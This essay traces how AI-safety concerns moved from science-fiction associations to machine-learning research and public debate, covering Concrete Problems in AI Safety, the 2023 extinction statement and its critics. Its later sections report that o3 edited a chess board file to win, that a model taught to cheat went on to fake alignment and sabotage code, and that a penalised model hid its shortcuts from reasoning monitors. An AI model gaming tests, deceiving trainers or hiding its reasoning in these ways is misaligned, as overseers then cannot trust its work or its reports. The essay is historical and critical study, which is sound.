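Horvitz wanted something more permanent than the AAAI panel, and in 2014 he persuaded Stanford University to host a study of AI's effects that would publish reports every five years for a century. In his plan, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) listed loss of control of AI systems as one of 18 topics. He called it a recurrent theme in science fiction but added that scientists had raised it too, a point he and Selman had not made so plainly in 2009. He asked what research would help people understand a possible intelligence explosion, and thought studies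 might either show the fears to be baseless or suggest how to lower the risk. He also worried that public anxiety could slow or stop useful AI research, and wanted to protect the field's autonomy for that reason.

*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016), the first report, appeared in September 2016, the same month as Etzioni's article. It covered transportation, health care, jobs and other parts of life in a typical North American city. Etzioni was one of the 17 authors. "Contrary to the more fantastic predictions for AI in the popular press", they wrote, they had found no cause for concern that AI was "an imminent threat to humankind" (quoted in the blog post *Artificial Intelligence and life in 2030*, 2016). They added that nobody had built machines with lasting goals and intentions of their own, or was likely to in the near future.

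As in 2009, a panel of experts had contrasted its view with a less serious one, this time that of the popular press. The finding did not contradict Russell, who had never said the threat was imminent, and the panel looked only as far as 2030. But a reader who knew the subject from newspapers could easily have concluded that the experts had examined the long-term worry and rejected it. At least four of the authors had signed the open letter the year before, so people could evidently sign it while feeling very little alarm.

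### Galanos on prestigious commentators

In *Exploring expanding expertise* (2019), the sociologist Vassilis Galanos traced how these warnings from well-known scientists and entrepreneurs spread through the press and into government policy documents in Britain, the United States and the European Union between 2014 and 2018. Galanos called them "expanding experts" because they had undoubted expertise in one field and spoke with authority on another. Galanos objected that AI experts were largely absent from the debate and recommended that governments consult more of them.

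The description fits Hawking and Musk well. Hawking's work on black holes gave him no special knowledge of machine learning, and the *Independent* clearly put his name first because readers knew it. The description doesn't fit Russell, who was writing about his own field, or Hinton, Bengio, Sutton and Dietterich, although signing a mild letter is a much smaller contribution than writing an article. AI researchers did take part, but the public may have missed them partly because of headlines like the *Independent*'s, which presented a warning co-written by Russell, a co-author of the standard textbook, as Hawking's.

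For a later thesis, *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Galanos interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain, mostly before 2020. They complained that hype led people to expect or fear more than specialists could deliver. Many also admitted that they often had to exaggerate a little to win funding. Consulting more specialists might therefore not have made the debate calmer or more accurate.

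The objection that people were speaking outside their expertise also applies to the skeptics. Ng knew how to build speech recognition and translation systems, but that did not show that he could predict what machines would do in hundreds of years. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, made this argument in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021). He called AI researchers without a background in safety the "wrong experts" and wrote that an expert on cement is not necessarily an expert on where to put a building's emergency exits.

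Yampolskiy drew his own boundary, which excluded most of the AI profession. He even cited the AAAI panel as an example of AI risk denial, although some of its members had recommended research on the subject. He also gave safety researchers too much credit by comparing them to people who plan emergency exits. Those planners can learn from many real fires, but nobody in 2016 had any experience of controlling a superintelligence.

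## Concrete Problems in AI Safety and the move into machine-learning research

In June 2016, three months before Etzioni published his poll, six machine-learning researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Etzioni told the press, "These are the right people asking the right questions." Dario Amodei, one of the six, recalled the remark in a conversation with Seth Baum, which Conn (2016) published as *Transcript*. Amodei thought people like Etzioni had doubted the long-term risks of AI largely because the subject was vague and they could not see how anyone would work on it.

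*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) answered that complaint with problems that researchers could study in existing systems. Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Google's neural-network laboratory, and John Schulman worked at OpenAI, then a new laboratory. Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford and Paul Christiano at Berkeley. Amodei had earlier worked at Baidu, where Ng was chief scientist. All six clearly knew the technology, whereas reporters had described Hawking and Musk as people who did not.

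### Accidents and five ways to cause them

The paper is about accidents, which Amodei and colleagues defined as unintended and harmful behavior that results from the poor design of an AI system. This excludes deliberate misuse. They also set aside privacy, fairness and the economic effects of AI, although they strongly supported work on all three. The definition could cover harm of any size, from a broken vase to a global catastrophe.

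They sorted accidents into five problems and illustrated each with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

| Problem | What goes wrong | What the cleaning robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective covers one task and ignores everything else | Knock over a vase because this lets it clean faster |
| Reward hacking | An easy trick scores well without doing the job | Disable its camera so that it finds no messes |
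| Scalable oversight | People know what they want but cannot check every action | Throw away a stray cellphone as if it were a candy wrapper |
| Safe exploration | The system has to try new actions in order to learn | Put a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| Distributional shift | Conditions differ from those in training | Use harsh factory chemicals in an office |

Side effects and reward hacking arise when designers specify the wrong objective. Oversight is a problem when designers can judge the result well but it is impractical to do so often. In safe exploration and distributional shift, the objective is right, but the system has not yet learned enough to pursue it safely.

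Some of these problems had already appeared in real systems. Amodei told Baum about speech recognizers that worked almost as well as a person on clear American speech but terribly on accented or noisy speech. Google's photo software had labeled Black people as gorillas, which he thought happened partly because its training data included too few Black people. He wanted such a program to detect when a picture was unlike its training data and answer more cautiously.

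### How a cleaning robot games its reward

Reward hacking later became the best known of the five problems. Suppose a designer wants a clean office. The robot has no direct way to measure cleanliness, so the designer relies on its camera and takes away one point per minute for each mess in view. The office starts with ten messes, and the robot can clean one a minute. Here is how three strategies compare:

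| Strategy | Points lost | Messes left |
|---|---|---|
| Clean one mess a minute | 55 | 0 |
| Switch off the camera at once | 0 | 10 |
| Spend the first minute throwing a cloth over everything | 10 | 10 |

A robot that cleans loses 10 points in the first minute, 9 in the second and so on down to 1, for a total of 55. A robot that learns from rewards tries different actions and repeats the ones that score best. If it happens to switch off its camera, it will tend to do so again, because no amount of cleaning scores as well. It doesn't need to know what the designer wanted or to want to cheat. The designer could add a penalty of 100 points for disabling the camera, but then using the cloth would become the best strategy, and the office would be just as dirty.

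Amodei and colleagues argued that mistakes like this designer's have general causes, which makes them a topic for research, though a skeptic could blame the designer's incompetence and ask for a better objective. One cause is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people use it as a target. For example, a robot that cleans well may use a lot of bleach, but if it earns points for using bleach, it can pour the bleach down the drain.

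Another cause of reward hacking is that every reward has to be computed somewhere, for example in a sensor, and a capable enough system could tamper with the reward there. Researchers call this wireheading. Amodei and colleagues found it especially worrying when a person supplies the reward, because the system would then have an incentive to coerce or harm that person. This is the part of their discussion of reward hacking that is closest to Bostrom's scenarios.

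"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gave a few real examples of reward hacking. An evolutionary algorithm meant to design a timekeeping circuit instead produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. Game-playing programs won by exploiting glitches. The paper conceded that designers could usually correct such problems in the simple systems of 2016 without much harm, but it predicted that reward hacking would become more common as systems grew more complex.

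*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* offered only partial remedies. Capping the total reward would not stop the robot from switching off its camera. Designers could also add a trip wire, a deliberate flaw that a well-behaved system would leave alone. They would then stop any system that exploited it, but a sufficiently capable system might recognize the trip wire and cheat in a less obvious way.

### Extreme scenarios and the "Futurist Community"

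Amodei and colleagues observed that public discussion of accidents had concentrated on extreme scenarios such as a superintelligent agent with the wrong objective, citing Bostrom's book. They held that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents productively. They wrote that invoking them could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision", citing two of the book's critics, Ernest Davis and Neil Lawrence.

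These sentences concern how to have a useful discussion and leave open whether the scenarios could happen. In its conclusion, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" called small accidents "a very concrete threat" and said the risk of larger ones was harder to gauge. It still called it prudent to develop an approach to safety that would remain relevant as systems became more powerful. People who feared superintelligence and people who thought the fear was silly could both have agreed with all of this.

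"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" drew a firmer line in its survey of related work, where it listed the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI under the heading "Futurist Community". The heading classifies people rather than arguments, and it is an odd name for an Oxford institute and an organization that had spent three years on mathematics. Amodei and colleagues wrote that MIRI worked "at a more philosophical level" and contrasted this with their own "empirical study of practical safety problems". MIRI had taken up mathematics partly because the subject was respected, but machine-learning researchers were now ranking experiments above it.

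This drew only a mild boundary between the two groups, which were close in practice. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" credited MIRI with studying several of the issues it discussed, including wireheading, and thanked Toby Ord, a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute, for helpful discussions. Christiano had a grant from the Future of Life Institute's research program.

Olah (2016) was blunter when he announced the paper on Google's research blog. His post, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". Amodei was pleased that reporters then wrote about practical engineers and left out the Terminator. Simon Fraser University's course notes, *Concrete AI Safety Problems*, begin with a superintelligent machine that kills everyone to make paperclips. They remark that many people find such ideas "more science-fiction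 than science", then turn to the paper for "real safety problems".

### What the paper kept and what it left out

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" kept Bostrom's central claim about goals almost unchanged. His machine harms people because its goal does not mention them, and the paper's robot breaks a vase for the same reason. Amodei and colleagues wrote that an agent with such an objective might cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage at its task. Bostrom's machine does this when it keeps recounting its 32 paperclips.

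Other parts of the argument changed when they were restated as machine-learning problems. Bostrom worried that people would be unable to control a machine far more intelligent than they were. The corresponding difficulty in the 2016 paper is that people have limited time to supervise a machine. Amodei explained to Baum that nobody would buy a robot that asked every two minutes whether an object belonged to someone.

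"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" addresses the worry about machines that gain power by suggesting a penalty on influence, so that a robot would not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. The paper considers using a standard measure of how precisely an agent can control its surroundings, but that measure doesn't capture the size of the agent's effects. A button that cuts off electricity to a million homes would count as very little influence, because the agent can only press it or leave it alone. The paper mentions resistance to shutdown, the subject of the off-switch game, only in parentheses.

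Amodei and colleagues left out the intelligence explosion, extinction, and any date for human-level AI. Seven years earlier, the AAAI panel had associated much the same ideas with futurists and science-fiction authors.

The remaining problems suited the way machine-learning researchers work. Ng had said in 2015 that he did not know how to work productively on the danger of evil machines. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested experiments. To study side effects, a researcher could build a simulated room full of vases, reward an agent only for moving a block, and rearrange the vases each time. The researcher can then measure whether the agent learns to avoid the vases without being told to, and improve the method. As with the theorems about power, a reviewer can judge the work without having an opinion on superintelligence. Amodei told Baum that his difference with people who worried about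 the long term was "more tactical", because he cared so much about this kind of feedback from experiments.

Experiments with vases are convenient, but they test a weak agent in a small room, so researchers have to argue separately that the method will still work for a much more capable agent.

### Workshops, agendas and ARCHES

Work on these questions had already begun to reach AI conferences, mostly through side events. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cites a 2014 symposium paper and a 2015 workshop paper, both from AAAI meetings and both by people connected with the Future of Humanity Institute. It also cites a talk at a NIPS symposium in December 2015 and a workshop called "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild" at ICML 2016, another leading conference. Workshops are usually easier to get into than a conference's main program, so new topics often appear there first.

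Many researchers still avoided long-term questions about AI. Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute watched four White House symposia on AI in the summer of 2016 and noticed that speakers often insisted on discussing only short-term issues. The same speakers described their own research in terms of control, transparency and bias, which also matter for more advanced systems.

Research agendas also moved toward machine learning. MIRI called its 2014 agenda *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* and another, published in 2016, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. The new title may only describe different research, but it would also have seemed less strange to machine-learning researchers. In a 2018 agenda, Jan Leike and colleagues proposed aligning agents by learning a reward function from people.

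In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger complained that they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. Critch worked at Berkeley. Krueger, who had met with mockery and then politeness as a doctoral student, was at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal.

Critch and Krueger suggested four explanations for why AI researchers had written little about the risk of human extinction. First, no single researcher can easily pursue an objective involving all of humanity. Second, computer scientists had no habit of writing about the harm their work might do. Third, research that might help prevent extinction usually has smaller, present-day uses too, and people cite those to explain it. Fourth, science fiction had popularized the idea before it was seriously studied, and journalists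 still relied on those stories, which Critch and Krueger called "a deterrent for some academics".

This is direct testimony that the association with science fiction discouraged research, but Critch and Krueger did not say how many people it had put off or cite a survey on that point. Their third explanation could account for much of the silence even if nobody feared ridicule. They did quote the 2016 survey that Dafoe had helped to run. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, and 48 percent wanted society to give more priority to reducing AI's risks, compared with 12 percent who wanted less. Researchers were therefore willing to estimate the chance of extinction in a survey, while their field's technical agendas hardly discussed it. Answering an anonymous question is much less risky for a researcher than mentioning extinction in a paper, although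 it also takes much less thought.

Critch and Krueger thought the machines of 2020 were too limited in ability and use to end humanity. But they also thought a machine could become a source of existential risk without reaching human-level intelligence. Their report considers how each of 29 research directions might help and what harm it might do.

### From thought experiments to observed behavior

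Almost everything the cleaning robot did in the 2016 paper was imaginary, as was Omohundro's earlier chess robot. Amodei and colleagues also imagined a program that plays a board game and tampers with the sensor that counts its score. Within a decade researchers had a similar real case. Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems, told language models to win at chess against Stockfish, a chess program they could not beat. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, reports that OpenAI's o3 hacked the game in 88 percent of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board, and never won fairly. The earlier o1-preview tried to hack it in 36 percent of 123 runs.

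Palisade had chosen a game the models could not win and left the file where they could access it, so these rates do not show how often the models cheat in ordinary work. But nobody had to assume human motives to explain the result. The models had an objective, and the only way to achieve it was one the experimenters had not asked for.

Reward hacking may also lead to worse behavior. Hubinger (2025) and colleagues at Anthropic and Redwood Research taught a language model about ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. To their surprise, it also cooperated with malicious people, pretended to share its trainers' aims, and attempted sabotage when it worked as a coding agent, even in the code for the study itself. The experiment shows that reward hacking can lead to other misbehavior, but not how often this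 would happen if the researchers had not taught the model about cheating.

Google reported a less deliberate case in October 2026, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which presented the company's approach to the safety of its new model. Anca Dragan had helped invent the off-switch game ten years earlier. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it for signs of cheating. In one training run, Google had accidentally applied a penalty, meant to discourage shortcuts, to the model's written reasoning as well.

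According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), open talk of shortcuts fell by 61 percent over the course of training, while features associated with reward hacking became 26 percent more common in the model's answers. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start of training to 36.4 percent by the end.

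Suppose that the features track the number of shortcuts, and that the model took 100 of them at the start. The totals would then be:

Start: 100 shortcuts, of which 11 silent and 89 mentioned

End: 126 shortcuts, of which 46 silent and 80 mentioned

On this assumption, the number of silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled, although anyone who only counted words about cheating would have thought the model was improving. Like the rule about the robot's camera, the penalty rewarded the absence of visible messes. In a comparable run where the process that gave the penalty could no longer see the reasoning, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in such talk.

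The finding is very weak evidence about extinction. Google analyzed one small run that was not part of any product, and the shortcuts were ways to score well on training tasks. The figures do not suggest that the model sought power, resisted shutdown or had plans beyond the task, and they cannot be used to calculate the probability that a later model will. But they do weaken one reason for confidence, because someone who expects to catch a dangerous machine by reading its reasoning now has to show that training has not removed the evidence from that reasoning while leaving the behavior in place.

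Google's report covers cheating in a chapter called "Loss of Control". In the same chapter, Google tests Good's old question of whether machines are speeding up the development of machines. It found no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end, though AI was automating some parts of it. The topics that Amodei and colleagues had left out to make the subject respectable were now headings in a company's safety report.

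### Diluted concern or relabeled speculation

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" restated the worry about superintelligence as a set of machine-learning problems in 2016, and researchers disagree about whether this lost anything important. Some think it lost the most important part. Critch and Krueger warned that a safety method that works on present systems but fails on more powerful ones could create "a false sense of security". A method that keeps a robot away from vases could do this if people took it as progress toward controlling a superintelligence.

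Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, extended the complaint to standards of evidence. Machine-learning researchers usually report a system's average performance, and most would consider a success rate of 99.9 percent excellent. But when a failure could cause an irreversible catastrophe, the remaining 0.1 percent is what matters. Navaie checked ten alignment papers and found that none cited independent verification of its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations seriously. The sample was very small, and he coded it alone. He calculated that the true share of papers with independent verification could be as high as 28 percent.

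Others suspect that the translation made speculation look like science. On this view, a respectable experiment on reward hacking may lend credibility to a prediction of extinction that it did not test. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, wrote that the 2016 paper "operationalized" the philosophical concerns of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. They traced side effects to the paperclip machine, reward hacking to Yudkowsky's scenarios and scalable oversight to the supervision of a superintelligence. They also described what they call the distraction argument. Many AI ethics researchers, who study harms such as discrimination by software that companies already use, object that work on long-term risks takes money, talent and attention away from people whom AI is hurting today.

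Amodei told Baum that Bostrom's scenarios were what would happen if an extremely powerful system had the problems in his own paper. That supports people who see the paper as a restatement of the old worry. But critics who find the paper too tame can also quote Amodei, because he wanted researchers to stick, for now, to the kinds of systems that people had already built.

The charge of relabeling is weak against the paper because reward hacking is a real fault in existing systems, wherever the idea came from. The charge is stronger against anyone who cites the chess games as evidence that AI will probably kill everyone. The paper did drop the intelligence explosion and extinction, as critics who think it diluted the concern say, but it kept the mismatch between what designers specify and what they want, on which most of Bostrom's argument depends. Researchers could not have measured that mismatch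 in a thought experiment.

Another criticism is that the paper's categories may not fit present accidents well either. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the five problems with real-world cases and looked for what existing frameworks do not adequately address in each case. Amodei and colleagues had classified accidents by where the technical process went wrong, which can easily leave out what a company or its customers did with the system afterward.

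### Who belongs to AI safety

When Amodei and colleagues set aside fairness and privacy in 2016, they also separated their subject from AI ethics. That boundary later came into dispute. In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. By that definition, work on bias, misinformation and privacy would belong to the field as much as work on machines that escape control.

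Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, but do not follow it in practice. Researchers often reserve the name "AI safety" for catastrophic risks from future systems, or treat safety as a branch of engineering. The philosophers stress that the choice of definition influences who works with whom, what gets funded and whom governments invite as experts. Gieryn had said much the same about the boundary of science. AI researchers had once kept some people at a distance as futurists, but those people now had enough standing that others objected to being left out of their field.

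An advantage of the broad definition is that people must judge each project on its merits. But it does not settle how a funder should divide money between fixing a biased hiring program that harms people now and preventing a catastrophe that may never happen. A researcher could accept the definition and still think one of the two deserves nearly all the money.

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the separation between safety and ethics research. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keyword lists and a language model, in that order, to select those on safety or ethics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They labeled 2,874 papers as purely about safety, 2,959 as purely about ethics and 609 as mixed. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one camp. Five percent of papers accounted for more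 than 85 percent of the connections between the camps.

Their tests indicate that so much separation would be very unlikely by chance. What the camps represent is less clear. A paper with only safety keywords counts as pure safety even if its authors care about hackers and have never thought about extinction, and one of the 12 conferences specialized in secure machine learning. A single keyword from the other list is enough to make an author mixed, and 51 percent of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers were mixed. Roytburg and Miller also left out preprints, and Critch and Krueger had noted in 2020 that much of the thinking about existential risk was still in informal writing.

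## The 2023 extinction statement and the charge of science fiction since

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that the world should treat reducing the danger of human extinction from AI as "a global priority", as it should with pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it. Two months earlier, the White House press secretary had laughed when a reporter asked about the same danger.

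The organizers deliberately kept the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* short. They wrote in the preamble that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts took those risks seriously. Something is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it and knows that the others know it. Researchers who worry in private cannot tell whether their colleagues would laugh, but seeing those colleagues' names on a public list shows them that their colleagues take the risks seriously too. The organizers were trying to help people escape what Price called a reputation trap.

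The statement gave no probability, date or cause of extinction, and proposed no measure against it. By Price's rule, someone who put the chance at 1 percent could honestly sign. The list of signatories therefore shows that they took the danger seriously, but not how likely they thought it was. The 2015 open letter was also worded so that many people could accept it, and it left out extinction for that reason.

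### Why "outsiders" no longer fitted

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed the signatories' credentials. Russell and Norvig had signed. So had two of the researchers who wrote the standard textbook on deep learning, and one who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. The two most cited computer scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, also signed, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The leaders of Meta, where LeCun was then chief AI scientist, did not.

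Several signatories had previously distanced themselves from the subject. Horvitz had chaired the AAAI panel that was "overall skeptical" of an intelligence explosion. Dario Amodei, by now the head of Anthropic, and John Schulman had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which left out extinction. In 2015 Ng had spoken for "those of us shipping AI technology", a group that these signatories now belonged to. Galanos's complaint about famous commentators from other fields did not apply to them. But nobody published a list of those who declined to sign, so the statement could not show what most of the profession thought.

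Hinton and Bengio had publicly changed their minds. Hinton resigned from Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks. He told the *New York Times* that he no longer thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives his estimate of the chance of human extinction from losing control of superintelligent machines as 50 percent. Bengio had suspected around 2015 that growing complexity might limit how intelligent machines could become. In 2023 he saw a "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic", a remark quoted in the proposal *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

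Hinton and Bengio reconsidered after the systems improved, which supports the view that slow progress had caused much of the earlier skepticism. Their work on neural networks qualifies them to judge how fast the technology is moving, but less so to judge what a superintelligence would want. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them for the same work, still disagreed with them.

### The case that the warning comes from fiction

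The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi open the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* by claiming that debates about AI "grow out of 1990s science fiction". They trace these debates to Vinge's essays and novels about the singularity, and argue that many of the people who built and funded modern AI believed this mythology and planned their businesses around it. The myths are therefore at least twenty years older than the language models that now seem to confirm them. In *Vico's Singularity*, Farrell adds that Vinge is the common ancestor of Silicon Valley's pessimists, who expect machines to crush humanity, and its optimists, who expect machines to help humanity spread through the cosmos.

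Unlike earlier critics, who had used fiction as a point of contrast, Farrell and Shalizi consider it a better kind of speculation than speculative non-fiction about AI. They admire Vinge's novels, and think that novelists usually handle complexity better than the non-fiction writers do and seldom set themselves up as prophets.

Alex Reisner made a related complaint in *The Atlantic* after attending the NeurIPS conference in December 2025. He objected to reports in which OpenAI and Anthropic called chatbots "dishonest" and "unfaithful", and concluded, in a passage that Futurism's *Fear and Loathing* quotes, that "science fiction often defeats science" in talk about AI. A panel of AI researchers had contrasted their views with those of novelists and futurists in 2009, and Reisner was now drawing the same contrast against the field's leading companies. His objection is fair when a word suggests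 a mind that nobody has shown to exist. But "unfaithful" also has a technical meaning, that a model's written reasoning does not match what produced its answer, and researchers can test for that without assuming that the model has a mind.

### Company interests and present harms

James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, added the charge of self-interest in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in the magazine *Noema*. He argued that the loudest prophets of superintelligence are the people building it. In his view, they present themselves as humanity's guardians by warning of catastrophe, and they justify enormous valuations for companies without steady profits by promising the last invention people will ever need. He also wrote that Bostrom's careful categories had "laundered existential risk into respectable discourse".

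O'Sullivan's best evidence comes from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, because it doubted his candor. Employees who had joined a company that talked of saving humanity threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman returned, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. O'Sullivan concluded that the company sets its concern for humanity aside when it conflicts with the interests of investors.

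He also listed people AI systems already harm. In Amazon's warehouses, software plans workers' routes and monitors their breaks. Content moderators, most of them in poorer countries, watch videos of abuse so that AI systems can learn to filter out such videos. O'Sullivan thinks governments neglect these people while setting up task forces for machines that do not exist. AI-ethics researchers had been making this argument for years. Timnit Gebru, one of the best known, and the philosopher Émile Torres traced the idea of existential risk to a group of movements that includes transhumanism and effective altruism, whose followers try to calculate how to do the most good.

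Together these charges amount to what philosophers call a debunking argument. If an idea from novels spread because engineers found it thrilling, and later because it helped companies raise money, people would have come to believe it whether or not it was true. A long list of signatories would then be poor evidence for the idea, and the 2023 statement offered little else.

### Replies about origins and motives

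The history is more complicated than Farrell and Shalizi suggest. Good published his argument in 1965, when Vinge was a student. Good did recommend taking science fiction seriously, so fiction was involved from the start, but readers can check his premises without knowing where he got them. The debunking argument can show that Altman's belief in an intelligence explosion is no reason to share it, but showing that Good was wrong still requires finding a false premise, as McDermott and Hanson tried to do. Similarly, explaining who rejected Combe's phrenology did not settle whether he was right.

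Self-interest also explains some believers' warnings much better than others'. Hinton left his company before he spoke out. Bengio and Russell are professors, and Yudkowsky was warning about superintelligence before there was an industry to profit from it. The treaty that quotes Bengio would stop the companies from building their most valuable product. The skeptics had interests too. A company that wants to release its models without restrictions gains if people think the danger is imaginary, though this is no evidence against LeCun's arguments.

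Many worried people have concluded that companies under commercial pressure cannot be trusted to restrain themselves, and the events at OpenAI support that conclusion. O'Sullivan himself suggests that developers could be required to show that a system is safe before releasing it, and that international agreements could limit the most dangerous research. People who fear extinction have asked for both. He does not rule out that machines could become dangerous enough to cause it, and he grants that the early theorists clarified questions about control.

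The charge of distraction can be partly tested. When Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and his colleagues released the statement, they said that people must also deal with the harm AI was already doing. Critics could reasonably answer that this is easy to say in a press release. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published better evidence in 2025, from survey experiments with 10,800 people. Those who read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more throughout. This counts against the idea that the public can worry about only one thing at a time. The experiments did not measure how legislators spend their time or how foundations spend their money, which is O'Sullivan's main complaint.

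### Objections to the content of the warning

Some critics did argue about machines. Farrell and Shalizi call it a category error to treat language models as self-motivated agents in the making. They describe a language model as a statistical summary of an enormous amount of human writing. They call it a social technology, like markets and bureaucracies, which also reduce a complicated world to something people can handle, such as a price or a form. The comparison raises questions that the literature on superintelligence rarely discusses, such as what happens to people whom the summary describes badly because little of the text is about them.

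It is less effective as an argument against danger. Farrell and Shalizi write that markets and bureaucracies have no intentions and can still look monstrous to the people they harm. Bostrom's argument also does not require human-like intentions, only a system that is good at finding means to an end. The language models that edited the chess file to beat Stockfish did this on a small scale.

In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist and author Cal Newport objected that Yudkowsky, in a long interview about his new book, had skipped the question of how anyone would build a superintelligence. Newport compared him to a speaker at a bioethics conference who lectures for an hour on fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus. The audience would interrupt to ask why anyone expected to clone one, and would laugh if the speaker had no specific answer.

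A safety researcher who doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence replied in the comments under Newport's essay. The researcher argued that a talk about fences would be quite sensible if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars on cloning a Tyrannosaurus, nearly all of them expected to succeed sooner or later, and some founders of the field thought it might kill everyone. The researcher thought superintelligence within 20 years was about as likely as not, and pointed out that people plan that far ahead for pensions and infrastructure.

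Newport had reasonably asked for evidence, and had offered some. In late 2025 he wrote that the best coding models struggled to produce anything beyond simple demonstrations. That is no longer true. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR reported that public models could complete, half the time, checkable tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. Completing long programming tasks is still well short of superintelligence, but Newport can no longer cite the weakness of coding models to dismiss the idea of machines that build better machines.

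In *Insidious Imaginaries*, the artist and researcher Dejan Grba (2025) attacked Bostrom's book directly. Grba saw no reason to believe that software with a fixed goal would adopt domination as its ultimate purpose. Bostrom did not claim that it would. In his account, a machine that calculates pi seeks resources as a means, and its ultimate purpose is still to calculate pi. Grba's essay also covers religion, fraud and bad prose in science fiction, so a reader may miss how little of it concerns the step from having a fixed goal to seeking resources.

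Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) made a more careful attempt. They searched two databases of academic journals in September 2024 and found 233 items on AI and existential risk. They removed duplicates and papers that did not meet their criteria, and at least two of the three authors read each of the 81 peer-reviewed papers that remained. They found many bold claims with little support and few papers that considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large companies. A considerable share tied the danger to consciousness or similar mental states. One paper held that AI would develop motivations as it became aware of its own mortality.

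This shows that peer review has let through some weak work on the subject. But Bareis and colleagues kept only papers that focus mainly on existential risk, so they probably missed much of the technical research, because technical researchers had often avoided mentioning extinction to make their work easier to accept. They also wrote that nobody can verify or falsify such futures. That is true of an undated prophecy, but narrower claims can be tested, such as the claim that a certain kind of training makes a model cheat.

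### How safety researchers draw boundaries

People in AI safety who once struggled to be heard now have journals, conferences and money, and can keep others out. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied them in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). An epistemic culture is a group's habits for producing knowledge and deciding what to believe. The paper describes how ideas about effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety brought several communities together, and how members spread these ideas through web forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions.

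So someone can learn about the danger on a forum, get career advice from people who believe in it, and win a prize from them for a paper about it. Such a community could easily confirm its own mistakes. But Ahmed and colleagues did not study comparable communities in similar depth, and people who study string theory or monetary policy also recruit and reward one another. Their account is good evidence of how the ideas spread, but not of whether this community is unusually closed. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a trade-off in which researchers who built their own institutions escaped academia's problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

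Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, asked what kinds of evidence researchers in AI safety and ethics accept. They surveyed 93 researchers, mostly found through an international conference on safe and ethical AI, and interviewed 17. They focused on research that collects data directly from people, such as interviews or experiments with chatbot users. Nearly everyone agreed that such work was valuable, but the technical researchers tended to value it less and worked less often with people from other disciplines. One interviewee complained of an "obsession with a single metric".

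Ranking benchmarks above interviews is a mild way of pushing work out of the field, much like the ranking of experiments above philosophy in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Money explains part of the ranking, since respondents named lack of time, funding and participants as the main obstacles. The interview volunteers also probably already cared about research with human subjects, so they may have noticed disrespect that others would have missed.

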